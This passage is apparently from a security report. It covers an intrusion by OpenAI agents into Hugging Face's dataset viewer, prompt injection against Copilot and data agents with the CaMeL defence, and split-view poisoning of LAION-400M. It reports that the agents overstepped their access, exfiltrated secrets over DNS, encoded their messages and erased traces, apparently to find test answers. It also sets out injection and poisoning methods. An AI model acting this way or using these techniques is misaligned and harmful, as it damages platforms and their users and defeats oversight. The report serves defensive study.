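The second flaw was a template injection, in which a program takes text meant as a value and evaluates it as code. Suppose a shop's letters use a template that begins "Dear NAME". Template languages can usually do calculations too, such as multiplying price by quantity on an invoice. A customer registers under a name that contains a sum, written the way the template language marks calculations. Sound software prints the sum exactly as the customer typed it. If the software instead pastes the name into the template before evaluating it, the letter shows the answer.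 The customer has then run code on the shop's computer, and may be able to run more harmful code.

At Hugging Face, the text came from a descriptor for fsspec, a Python library that lets programs open files wherever they are stored. A descriptor lists the pieces of a dataset and where to find each one. A long web address can recur thousands of times in this list, so the format allows templates to abbreviate it. The loader evaluated the templates with Jinja2, a template language for Python, but without Jinja2's sandbox, which restricts what an expression can access. An uploader could run operating-system commands on the worker by putting an expression where the loader expected part of an address.

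Other developers have made the same mistake. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Dynaconf package* reports that Dynaconf, a Python library for managing settings, evaluated templates inside configuration values without a sandbox. Jupyter Enterprise Gateway, which runs notebook code on shared machines, had a template injection flaw that could expose a credential and lead to control of the whole system, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Jupyter_enterprise_gateway package*. The mistake is easy to make because someone who adds templates to a settings format probably expects the settings to come from a colleague.

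OpenAI also describes a third technique, which is missing from Hugging Face's summary of the two entry routes. On 11 July an agent used a different HDF5 trick to make a worker read past the end of a block of memory and return a small part of the adjacent data. The HDF Group was right that the external storage technique involved no memory error, but reading past the end of a block is a memory error in some piece of software. A platform that only refuses external references would still be vulnerable to this third technique.

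### How the account changed

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face had instead blamed "two code-execution paths", a "remote-code dataset loader" and the template injection. "Remote code" was the company's long-standing term for loading scripts, as in the argument `trust_remote_code`, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that production machines were still running them. Eleven days later, the timeline described one path that exposed files and one that executed code. OpenAI's report supports the later version, since it states that the agent behind the HDF5 read did not execute operating-system commands.

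The correction matters because an engineer running a similar service might have relied on the first version and checked only that loading scripts were off. An attacker could then still have used HDF5 files to read the local disk. News sites also repeated the first version. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) did so on 21 July, before the correction. Forkast still wrote of "both code-execution paths" in an article that listed the timeline among its sources.

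Hugging Face also edited the timeline later. It originally wrote that the agents had read challenge solutions stored in five datasets. The version that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quoted on 3 August instead refers to five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The company also corrected the duration. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face. Neither edit changed the explanation of how the agents got in.

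### Why one worker was enough

Hugging Face's workers had much more than they needed to turn files into tables, a job that takes little beyond the files, some memory and a place to put the result. Their environment contained secrets, which made the HDF5 read serious even before any code ran. The agents recovered a working pair of cloud storage credentials from one worker's environment data.

The workers could also reach the cloud provider's metadata service. A program on a rented machine can request a temporary credential from this service, so the developer doesn't have to store a permanent one on disk, as Datadog Security Labs explains for Google's version. This is sensible as long as the developer trusts everything on the machine, because an intruder's code running there can request the credential too. The agents used Amazon's version to take on the identity of the machine the worker ran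 on, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, software that spreads containers over a group of machines called a cluster. Credentials that work in only one cluster can limit the effects of a break-in, but several of Hugging Face's clusters shared an internal connector, and a set-up error had given the connector's account full administrative rights. When the agents stole that account's credential late on 11 July, they gained control of several clusters at once, according to noze. OpenAI says they gained administrator-equivalent access to only one connected cluster, and a container with special privileges in another. In either version, a flaw in software for previewing datasets led to access to clusters that had nothing to do with previews.

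The agents ran code on 41 of the viewer's workers, then reached Hugging Face's internal network, an internal database and private source code.

Noze concludes that identities contributed more than code to making the compromise a serious incident. The spread between clusters is hard to explain otherwise, because neither flaw in the loader gave access to a second cluster by itself. But the two flaws gave the agents their first credentials, so a platform has reason both to fix the loader and to limit what its workers can reach.

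### The control that held

The agents first tried to make the loader fetch credentials from the metadata service over the network. According to the security software company Elastic, this failed because the loader accepted only web addresses on an approved list. The agents then turned to local files.

The approved list could not stop an HDF5 read. The HDF5 file itself came from the hub, and the path inside it pointed to a local file, not a web address. The HDF5 library read that file directly from disk, so there was no network request to check. Noze gives a slightly different account, in which the dataset's configuration named local paths where the loader expected web addresses. Heber's account for the HDF Group and OpenAI's report both put the paths inside the HDF5 files. Under either account, the list didn't cover the local files because it applied only to remote addresses.

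The list mattered even less once the agents could run code, because it restricted only what the loader would fetch for a dataset. A program on the worker could contact the metadata service without using the loader.

A network rule that kept workers from contacting the metadata service would have denied the agents the machine's identity. Hugging Face introduced such a rule after the attack. Forkast says network controls "will not save you" when the flaw is in local processing, which is true for the file read but not for the agents' access to the machine's identity.

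### What the agents reached

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents, according to its replay page, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. They ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and the busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677. The total is a poor measure of the harm because it includes many failed attempts and two days of activity before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

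It is also a minimum, because investigators rebuilt the sequence largely from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and could decipher most but not all of the disguised messages. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the agents' encoding.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content other than the five datasets. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches made through the dataset server. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but that the agents still opened one secret object containing 136 keys.

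### How strong is the evidence of no tampering?

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the hub), and that its published packages and container images were clean. The agents had gained write access to some of the company's code repositories, so readers had good reason to ask how the company knew this.

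The evidence is strongest for software. Investigators compared the published packages and container images with their expected hashes and found that they matched. They also reviewed the code repositories and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated build steps. A matching hash is good evidence only if the expected value comes from before the attack or from a place the agents could not write to, because otherwise they could have replaced both the package and the value.

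Investigators found that the agents had read the viewer's internal database but not written to it, and network records showed no bulk extraction. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that these findings apply only to the machines and logs that Hugging Face examined. That limit matters because of what an outside investigation, based on public traces, reported in September. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, the agents had tried to remove traces of their work and had smuggled data out through DNS requests, the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. Records of large transfers might not reveal a few keys leaving by that route.

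None of this is evidence that the agents changed anyone's dataset. Tampering seems unlikely because the agents appear to have been looking for answers to a test, and altering other people's data would not have helped them. Users who depended on a particular dataset could still check it themselves.

Users can best check a file by comparing the SHA-256 hash of a copy downloaded before 10 July with the hash of the same file on the hub now. A revision pin is less useful because the user still relies on the hub, whose integrity is in doubt, to return the right bytes. If the hashes differ, the commit history may show an ordinary update by the owner.

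Owners can also look for commits they didn't make. The agents held working credentials for other people's accounts, and a commit made with a stolen token would look much like one made by the owner. Hugging Face advised all users to review recent activity on their accounts and replace their access tokens.

The viewer's Parquet copies are worth checking separately, because the agents had entered the worker machines that produced them. Nothing suggests that the agents altered any of these copies, but a user who relies on a copy from those days can convert the original files again and compare the rows. Comparing the hashes of the two Parquet files wouldn't work well, since different conversion settings can produce different bytes from the same rows.

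Users can't check whether somebody read their private data, because reading a file doesn't change it. Only the company's logs could show the access, and users have to rely on the company's interpretation of them. Outside forensic specialists supported Hugging Face's investigation, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate OpenAI's key findings. Those reviews make the companies' accounts more credible, although both companies chose what to publish.

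### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader. It blocked containers from reaching the metadata service, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. The internal connector now uses a separate credential for each cluster. The company also tightened its rules on which containers a cluster will start.

Hugging Face's last group of repairs was to its alerts. According to noze, several monitoring systems had detected parts of the attack, but nobody had combined the signals or raised their priority in time. A serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes, including on weekends, when most of this intrusion took place.

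### A worker with nothing to steal

These repairs suggest that any service that opens strangers' files should open them in a program that has no credentials.

A service could divide the job among three programs. A fetcher downloads the dataset from the hub and passes it on without opening it. A reader, which has no network connection, opens the files and writes out rows. A publisher then checks that the output has the expected form and copies it to the cache. Only the fetcher and publisher need credentials. An attacker who has taken over the reader can write anything to its output, so the publisher must treat that output as untrusted, and the output should be in a very simple format.

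The reader should refuse every reference to something outside the dataset, whether the reference is in an HDF5 file or a table of file names. Developers will probably miss a case, as Keras's did twice, so the reader's disk should hold only the uploaded files and the software needed to open them. Then a reference that gets past the check won't expose anything confidential.

A dataset loader should not evaluate templates in settings written by strangers. Using Jinja2's sandbox would be better than what Hugging Face had, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) describes a flaw that let a template's author escape that sandbox and run any Python code. Uploaders can instead write out the full addresses before they publish, though this makes the file longer. If that is impractical, the loader can replace a fixed list of names with plain text, without evaluating any expressions.

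Isolation protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, according to The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 and Two August Events*, HDF5 2.2.0 fixed a memory error that a malicious file could trigger. No rule about external references would have prevented that error. A file reader should run in a container or, better, a small virtual machine, which doesn't share the host's kernel. It should have time and memory limits and no access to the metadata service. Its block on network traffic has to include DNS.

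Each job should also start with a clean reader. If the same reader opens a private dataset and then a stranger's file, a memory error could expose the private data to the stranger. Leftover files are also a risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) records a flaw in Hugging Face's `datasets` library that let someone with access to a machine leave links at predictable locations, so that when a later user unpacked an archive, it overwrote files elsewhere. Using a new disk for every job removes any links an earlier job left behind.

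The fetcher and publisher are still worth attacking, so their credentials should expire quickly and work in only one cluster. The publisher might be allowed to add rows to the cache but not to read the queue or change anyone's repository. Then, if an attacker stole its credential, the platform could discard the affected part of the cache and rebuild it from the original files.

A program that only turns files into rows is also easier to monitor, because it has almost no reason to open a command shell. On a developer's laptop, shells and download tools start all day. Elastic recommends watching for workers that start either one, and for stolen credentials in use elsewhere. The advice is sound, although Elastic sells software that does this.

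Starting a clean virtual machine for every job takes time and money, especially on a hub with a million datasets. A platform that can't adopt the whole design at once should begin by removing secrets from its workers and blocking the metadata service. Neither change depends on predicting the next flaw in a file format. If both had been in place on 11 July, the HDF5 read would have returned the worker's source code and an environment without passwords, and the template injection would have given the agents a machine without cloud credentials they could use.

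## Instructions hidden in retrieved documents: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike a worker that only converts files, an office assistant needs access to secrets, because people use it to find things in their own email and documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that runs on a language model and can read whatever the employee using it can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a stranger could make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee an email containing only text. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

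### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

A payroll program's instructions are in its code, and it treats an employee's address only as a value, so the words in the address don't change how it calculates pay. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what should come next from the whole sequence. A developer can label a document as data, but the labels are also text, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them.

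In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), software developer Simon Willison calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately. Nobody knows an equally reliable way to make a model obey one part of its input and only read another.

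Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester adds an unrelated instruction, either to the part the model should obey or to the part it should treat as data, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction only when it appears in the part to be obeyed. Models separate the two parts only to some degree, so the test gives a score rather than a pass or fail.

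*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile text where a model will later retrieve it. Until then, most people had assumed that an attacker would type the text into the model directly. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built with GPT-4. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page, hidden text on the page could influence the answers. The paper also described a possible attack in which an assistant reads a hostile email, looks up personal data and sends it out. EchoLeak came close to this two years later, in a product that businesses were already using.

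### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. If an employee asks when a project is due, Copilot searches the employee's email and files and puts the closest matches next to the question. The matches might include an internal budget and an email from someone outside the company.

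In EchoLeak, the outside email contained hidden instructions. It could sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made the search return it, even if the question wasn't about the email or its sender. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), the model could then follow the instructions, collect sensitive details from the other material in its input and produce an answer that sent those details to the attacker's server. The employee had to use Copilot but didn't have to click on anything, so reports called the flaw "zero-click".

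Copilot was a confused deputy, like the server in the HDF5 example. It used its own access to the company's documents on behalf of a sender who had none.

Microsoft checked incoming text for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers, and used a browser rule to limit which sites an answer could load content from. Aim Labs got past all of these defenses. Filters like these are hard to make complete because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways and keep trying until one works. Willison argues that, for this reason, even a filter that catches 99% of attacks would fail as a security measure.

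Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Both disclosed it publicly on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and it fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

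Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability. On the day of publication, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right, since the variants he had in mind relied on the user clicking a link. A related flaw soon followed in ChatGPT's Deep Research, where an email with hidden instructions could make the feature search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company that monitored only its own machines could have missed it. OpenAI fixed this flaw in early August 2025.

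Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when a system can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside emails apart from internal documents in the model's input. That would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also make Copilot less useful. An employee answering a customer's question about a late order, for example, needs Copilot to read the customer's email and the company's records together.

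### Instructions in a dataset

An agent that analyses a dataset has the same problem. It usually reads the dataset card (the description on the dataset's page), lists the columns and prints some rows before it calculates anything. All that text enters the model's input. Someone attacking users of the cookery dataset could put an instruction in a recipe's notes, a column name, the card or a comment in a settings file.

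Parquet and an isolated reader don't help here. The reader would correctly copy the sentence into its output, and the harm would come later, on the machine of whoever gave the rows to an agent.

The dataset's owner may not know that the instruction is there, because other people can write some of the entries. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of a merchant who hides a command in the description of a matcha tea in a shop's database. When an agent summarises the shop's products, it reads the description and deletes a table of users. Datasets copied from the web can also pick up instructions by accident. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected about 15,300 injected strings from live websites, and anyone who saved those pages as training or test data would have saved the strings too.

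### What happens when agents read planted text

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant tests, which covered six agents that answer questions by querying databases and running code. Four were open-source, and two were commercial services from Databricks and Google (BigQuery). The researchers wrote 350 attacks, 25 for each of 14 techniques, and tailored them to the real table and column names of business databases. In some techniques, the attacker was the person asking the questions. The table shows six techniques in which the attacker had planted something for an innocent user's agent to find.

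| What the attacker planted | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands in cells or column comments | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
| Program code in notes, file paths or settings | 0% | not tested | 16–68% |
| False claims about access rights | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
| False facts in column comments or notes | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| A document that contradicts the database | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
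| A forged policy document | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |

For the first three rows, Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success. For the other three, the agent's answer had to come within 10% of the false figure the attacker wanted. Each percentage is based on only 25 attempts, so small differences mean little. Some of the low figures for open-source agents are also misleading because one agent, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database.

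The commercial services mostly resisted instructions to do something forbidden, and Databricks' agent often cited the policy it was following. They were much worse at resisting false evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a column comment says to use revenue as stored, but a planted file says to multiply all revenue by 1.5. An agent that follows the file would report $3 million for a company that earned $2 million. This breaks no rule, because nobody told the agent which source to prefer. The same false claim did less harm in a column comment, because agents often didn't read the comments.

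Wang and colleagues ran DB-GPT, one of the open-source agents, with four models. Which attack worked more often depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent accepted the contradicting document 52% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for the other three. But planted database commands worked 24% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 48% with GPT-5.2.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted instructions in 500 real README files, the introductory documents that come with software projects. A commercial agent installing the software sent private data to the attacker in up to 85% of attempts. Malicious instructions are especially easy to hide in README files because agents are supposed to follow the set-up instructions there. None of the 15 people in a small user study noticed the planted text, and none of the 18 automatic defences tested could catch it reliably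 without also flagging too many harmless files. A dataset card on Hugging Face is the README file of its repository, so an agent that follows a card's loading instructions faces a similar risk.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, including work on files and data, with instructions hidden in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of cases, so when an attack failed, the user would seldom have been warned. On a subset of especially successful attacks, telling the agent to be careful cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate models that screen text for attacks cut it only to about 44%. The newest models in this test, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest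 available.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the lowest rates, from a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Success was harder to achieve in this contest because the agent had to do something harmful and also hide it from the user. Even a 0.5% rate would matter for a popular dataset, because the attack would succeed about five times if a thousand agents read the file.

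*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on industrial documents such as product specifications and safety sheets, and 65.1% of its 3,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks that falsified the model's output were again the most successful, working 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task, while attempts to extract data worked 61% to 71% of the time. A defence that only stops agents from taking forbidden actions would not stop the most successful attacks in either study.

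### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in 2025. It limits what any text from outside can do, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. The system builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work and another reads the untrusted material.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model, called the privileged model, receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.

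An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, then runs the program. For the two extractions, it calls the second model, known as the quarantined model, which reads the notes but has no tools and must return a value of the expected type, such as one email address. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to delete files, no files are deleted, because the quarantined model can't delete anything, the program has no step that does, and the privileged model never receives the instruction.

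The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. In Willison's original design, the assistant would then have sent Bob's document to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The false address is tagged as coming from the notes, and anything calculated from it inherits that tag. Before the interpreter sends the document, it runs a policy, a short function that a developer wrote for the email tool. The policy can require a recipient whom the user already trusts, or one with permission to read the document. If the address fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

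CaMeL's tags are a form of provenance that takes effect while the agent is working, so they can stop the email before it goes out. A commit history, by contrast, can help an investigator find out later who changed the notes.

### Results on AgentDojo

The developers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle everyday work such as messages, travel plans and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), two injections counted as successful. In one, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which AgentDojo's automatic scoring wrongly counted as following the injected instructions.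 In the other, the user had told the agent to make a payment as instructed in a document that the attacker had changed.

Later reruns confirmed the security but found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as the paper's own system. Garby and colleagues repeated 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed 37.5% of the tasks, compared with 67% to 71% with policies off.

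The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because both papers present rival systems and neither rerun exactly reproduces the original test. The drop occurs because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. If a user asks the assistant to pay a bill, the amount and the account number come from the bill, and a strict policy will block the agent from using them.

Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that fail because of CaMeL's policies from those that fail anyway. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so writing the plan before reading the data was generally enough to stop it. Even in the other 47, CaMeL without policies resisted the attack in at least 138 of 141 runs with each model. On AgentDojo, the policies therefore halved CaMeL's usefulness to stop a few more attacks. Real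 attackers might succeed more often against CaMeL without policies, because AgentDojo is older than CaMeL and its attacks weren't designed to get around it.

A policy can require the user's approval for a tool call instead of blocking it, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Data tracking can at least reduce the number of requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested agents based on FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL. Agents that asked for approval only when a tool call failed a policy check needed a person 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an agent without data tracking, and completed as many tasks.

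### Gaps between agents and inside the interpreter

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with its policies off. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages and the third coordinated them. A user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents to handle it treated it correctly as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent took the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so it wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

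Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The flaw rarely let attacks succeed in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows how a company's agents pass work to each other could target it.

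Garby and colleagues found a subtler problem in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL tags a variable as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not if the step leaves it unchanged. For example, a program might set a marker to "rich" and then change it to "not rich" if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker stays "rich" and untagged, so the program may send it to anyone, and the recipient can tell that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built their own system on computer-checked mathematical proofs that rule out such leaks.

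CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time, as the program runs, so a forbidden step near the end can waste all the work before it. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries again.

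### Data that decide the next step, and data that are false

CaMeL is less suited to data analysis than to office tasks, because an analyst often can't plan the second step before seeing the result of the first. If a column contains dates in three formats, the agent has to detect and clean them. CaMeL's planner has no access to the column's contents, so its plan must cover in advance whatever the quarantined model might report.

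Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this approach with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner wrote branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice that might or might not appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could choose which planned branch the agent followed by making the screen misleading. For example, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to a hostile site. Similarly, a false value in a dataset's status column might make an agent take the wrong branch.

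False data can also produce a wrong answer even when every step goes as planned. In the revenue example, a CaMeL agent would read the planted file, multiply by 1.5 and report $3 million to the person who asked. That person is allowed to see the figure, so no policy would block it. Garby and colleagues consider the payment document that worked against the original CaMeL an example of the same limit, and their own system failed on a similar task in two of its 1,296 attacked runs.

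Provenance tags could help with the revenue example if a developer used them to rank sources. Wang and colleagues recommend making such priorities explicit, so that an uploaded file can't override the database's definition of revenue. A ranking won't help if the attacker has changed the revenue rows, because the false values then come from the source the agent is supposed to trust.

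## Image datasets published as lists of web addresses: LAION-400M

An attacker can also plant false data at a source that developers trust, without changing the published dataset. LAION-400M is exposed to this. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2021 for training models that connect images with text. It lists the web addresses of about 408 million pictures, with captions. Anyone who wants the pictures must download them from the original websites, some of which have since changed owners.

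### Why the list contains no pictures

LAION examines the images when it makes a list. For LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, it took image addresses and alt text (descriptions that web pages provide for people who can't see the images) from Common Crawl. It then downloaded the images, discarded small or broken ones and scored the rest with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes these steps and mentions an estimate that LAION-5B has 700 million duplicate images.

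Size is one reason to publish only the addresses and captions. DataComp, a project for comparing ways to assemble image datasets, offers a list whose basic table takes up 3 TB at the largest scale, while the pictures take up 450 TB. There is also a legal reason. LAION argues in *Questions, answered* that EU and German law allows anyone to publish such lists for research. It also says that it has no pictures to delete when somebody asks, because it doesn't store or distribute any.

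### One address, two pictures

In split-view poisoning, an attacker replaces the picture at a listed address, so later downloaders receive a different picture from the one the curator saw. Suppose a bakery's website has a photograph with the caption "apple pie on a plate", and LAION lists it. The bakery closes and its domain expires. An attacker registers the domain and serves a picture of a stop sign from the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets a stop sign with a caption about apple pie.

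The attacker can't change the caption, because it is stored in LAION's list. But the list is public, so the attacker can search it for useful captions before buying a domain. Breaking into a working website would achieve the same result. Carlini and colleagues studied only expired domains, which anyone can buy legally and without technical skill.

### What $60 could buy

The original study covered ten datasets, from a 2010 collection of celebrity photographs to LAION's billion-image lists. In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in each list from two data centres in different regions. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that the name didn't exist, which should exclude most temporary faults. They classed an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it in August 2022. They left out names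 that resellers already owned, because buying those is often slow and expensive.

They then ranked the domains that could be bought by how many listed images each one supplied per dollar. The table shows seven of the ten datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
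| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M's 408 million images for $60 a year. That is about 40,800 images, or 680 per dollar. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of at least 204,000 images, which is fewer per dollar because the attacker would first buy the domains with the most images per dollar.

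Older lists generally had more expired domains, but a new list isn't safe either. COYO-700M came out during the study, on 30 August 2022, and that day an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

The researchers used 0.01% as a reference point because of an earlier experiment. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of the 3 million examples in CC3M, and the resulting model misclassified pictures with a small patch added. They needed to poison as few as three examples to make it misclassify one particular picture. In that experiment, however, the attacker could also write the captions.

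### Who was still downloading

Poisoning a list does no harm if nobody still downloads the images. To check whether anyone did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that supplied many images and three chosen at random. Their server logged each request and returned a "file not found" error, so the image was still missing for downloaders, as it had been before the purchase.

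The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary visitors and web crawlers. The researchers therefore counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their six domains, including at least one on each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images. For CC3M, these rules reduced the count for one month from 2,401 computers to 64. The order of the requests also supports the count, because the lists are in random order and many computers requested the images in exactly that order, which an ordinary crawler would be unlikely to do.

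Across all ten datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. LAION-400M, at ten a month, accounts for about 60 of them. The true number of exposed users may be higher, because many people download smaller collections drawn from LAION's lists, and the 90% rule would exclude many of those downloads. The logs don't show what people did with the pictures, so it is unclear how many downloads led to a trained model.

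### No attack found

Because the attack is so cheap, someone might already have tried it. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different images. Comparing images by appearance, they found one such domain in CC3M, owned by a reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing exact files, they found two more candidates, but those registrations had only lapsed and the original owners still had the domains.

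The researchers examined a few thousand of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. The search could have missed a small attack, and it did not cover anything after August 2022. An attacker would need only about a thousand addresses to affect one particular picture.

### What a thousand pictures can do

The researchers tested the effect by training a CLIP-type model on LAION-400M. They replaced pictures only in their own copy, so nobody else received the poisoned ones.

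One aim was to make the model mistake a chosen picture for something else. For the label "apple", for example, the researchers found 1,000 entries whose captions mentioned apples and whose pictures were on domains that could be bought. They replaced all 1,000 pictures with the same unrelated one. They did this with ten labels, choosing domains that together cost no more than $1,000. The trained model gave the chosen picture the false label in 60% of cases.

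The other aim was to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that uses CLIP to compare pictures with a list of forbidden subjects. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures and used each one to replace 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe. The paper gives a success rate of over 90% in its main text and 90% in an appendix, so the filter wrongly flagged at least nine of the ten.

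A thousand images make up about 0.00025% of the dataset. At a thousand images per target, the 40,800 images that $60 could buy would be enough for about 40 targets, although the cheapest domains might not have enough images with suitable captions.

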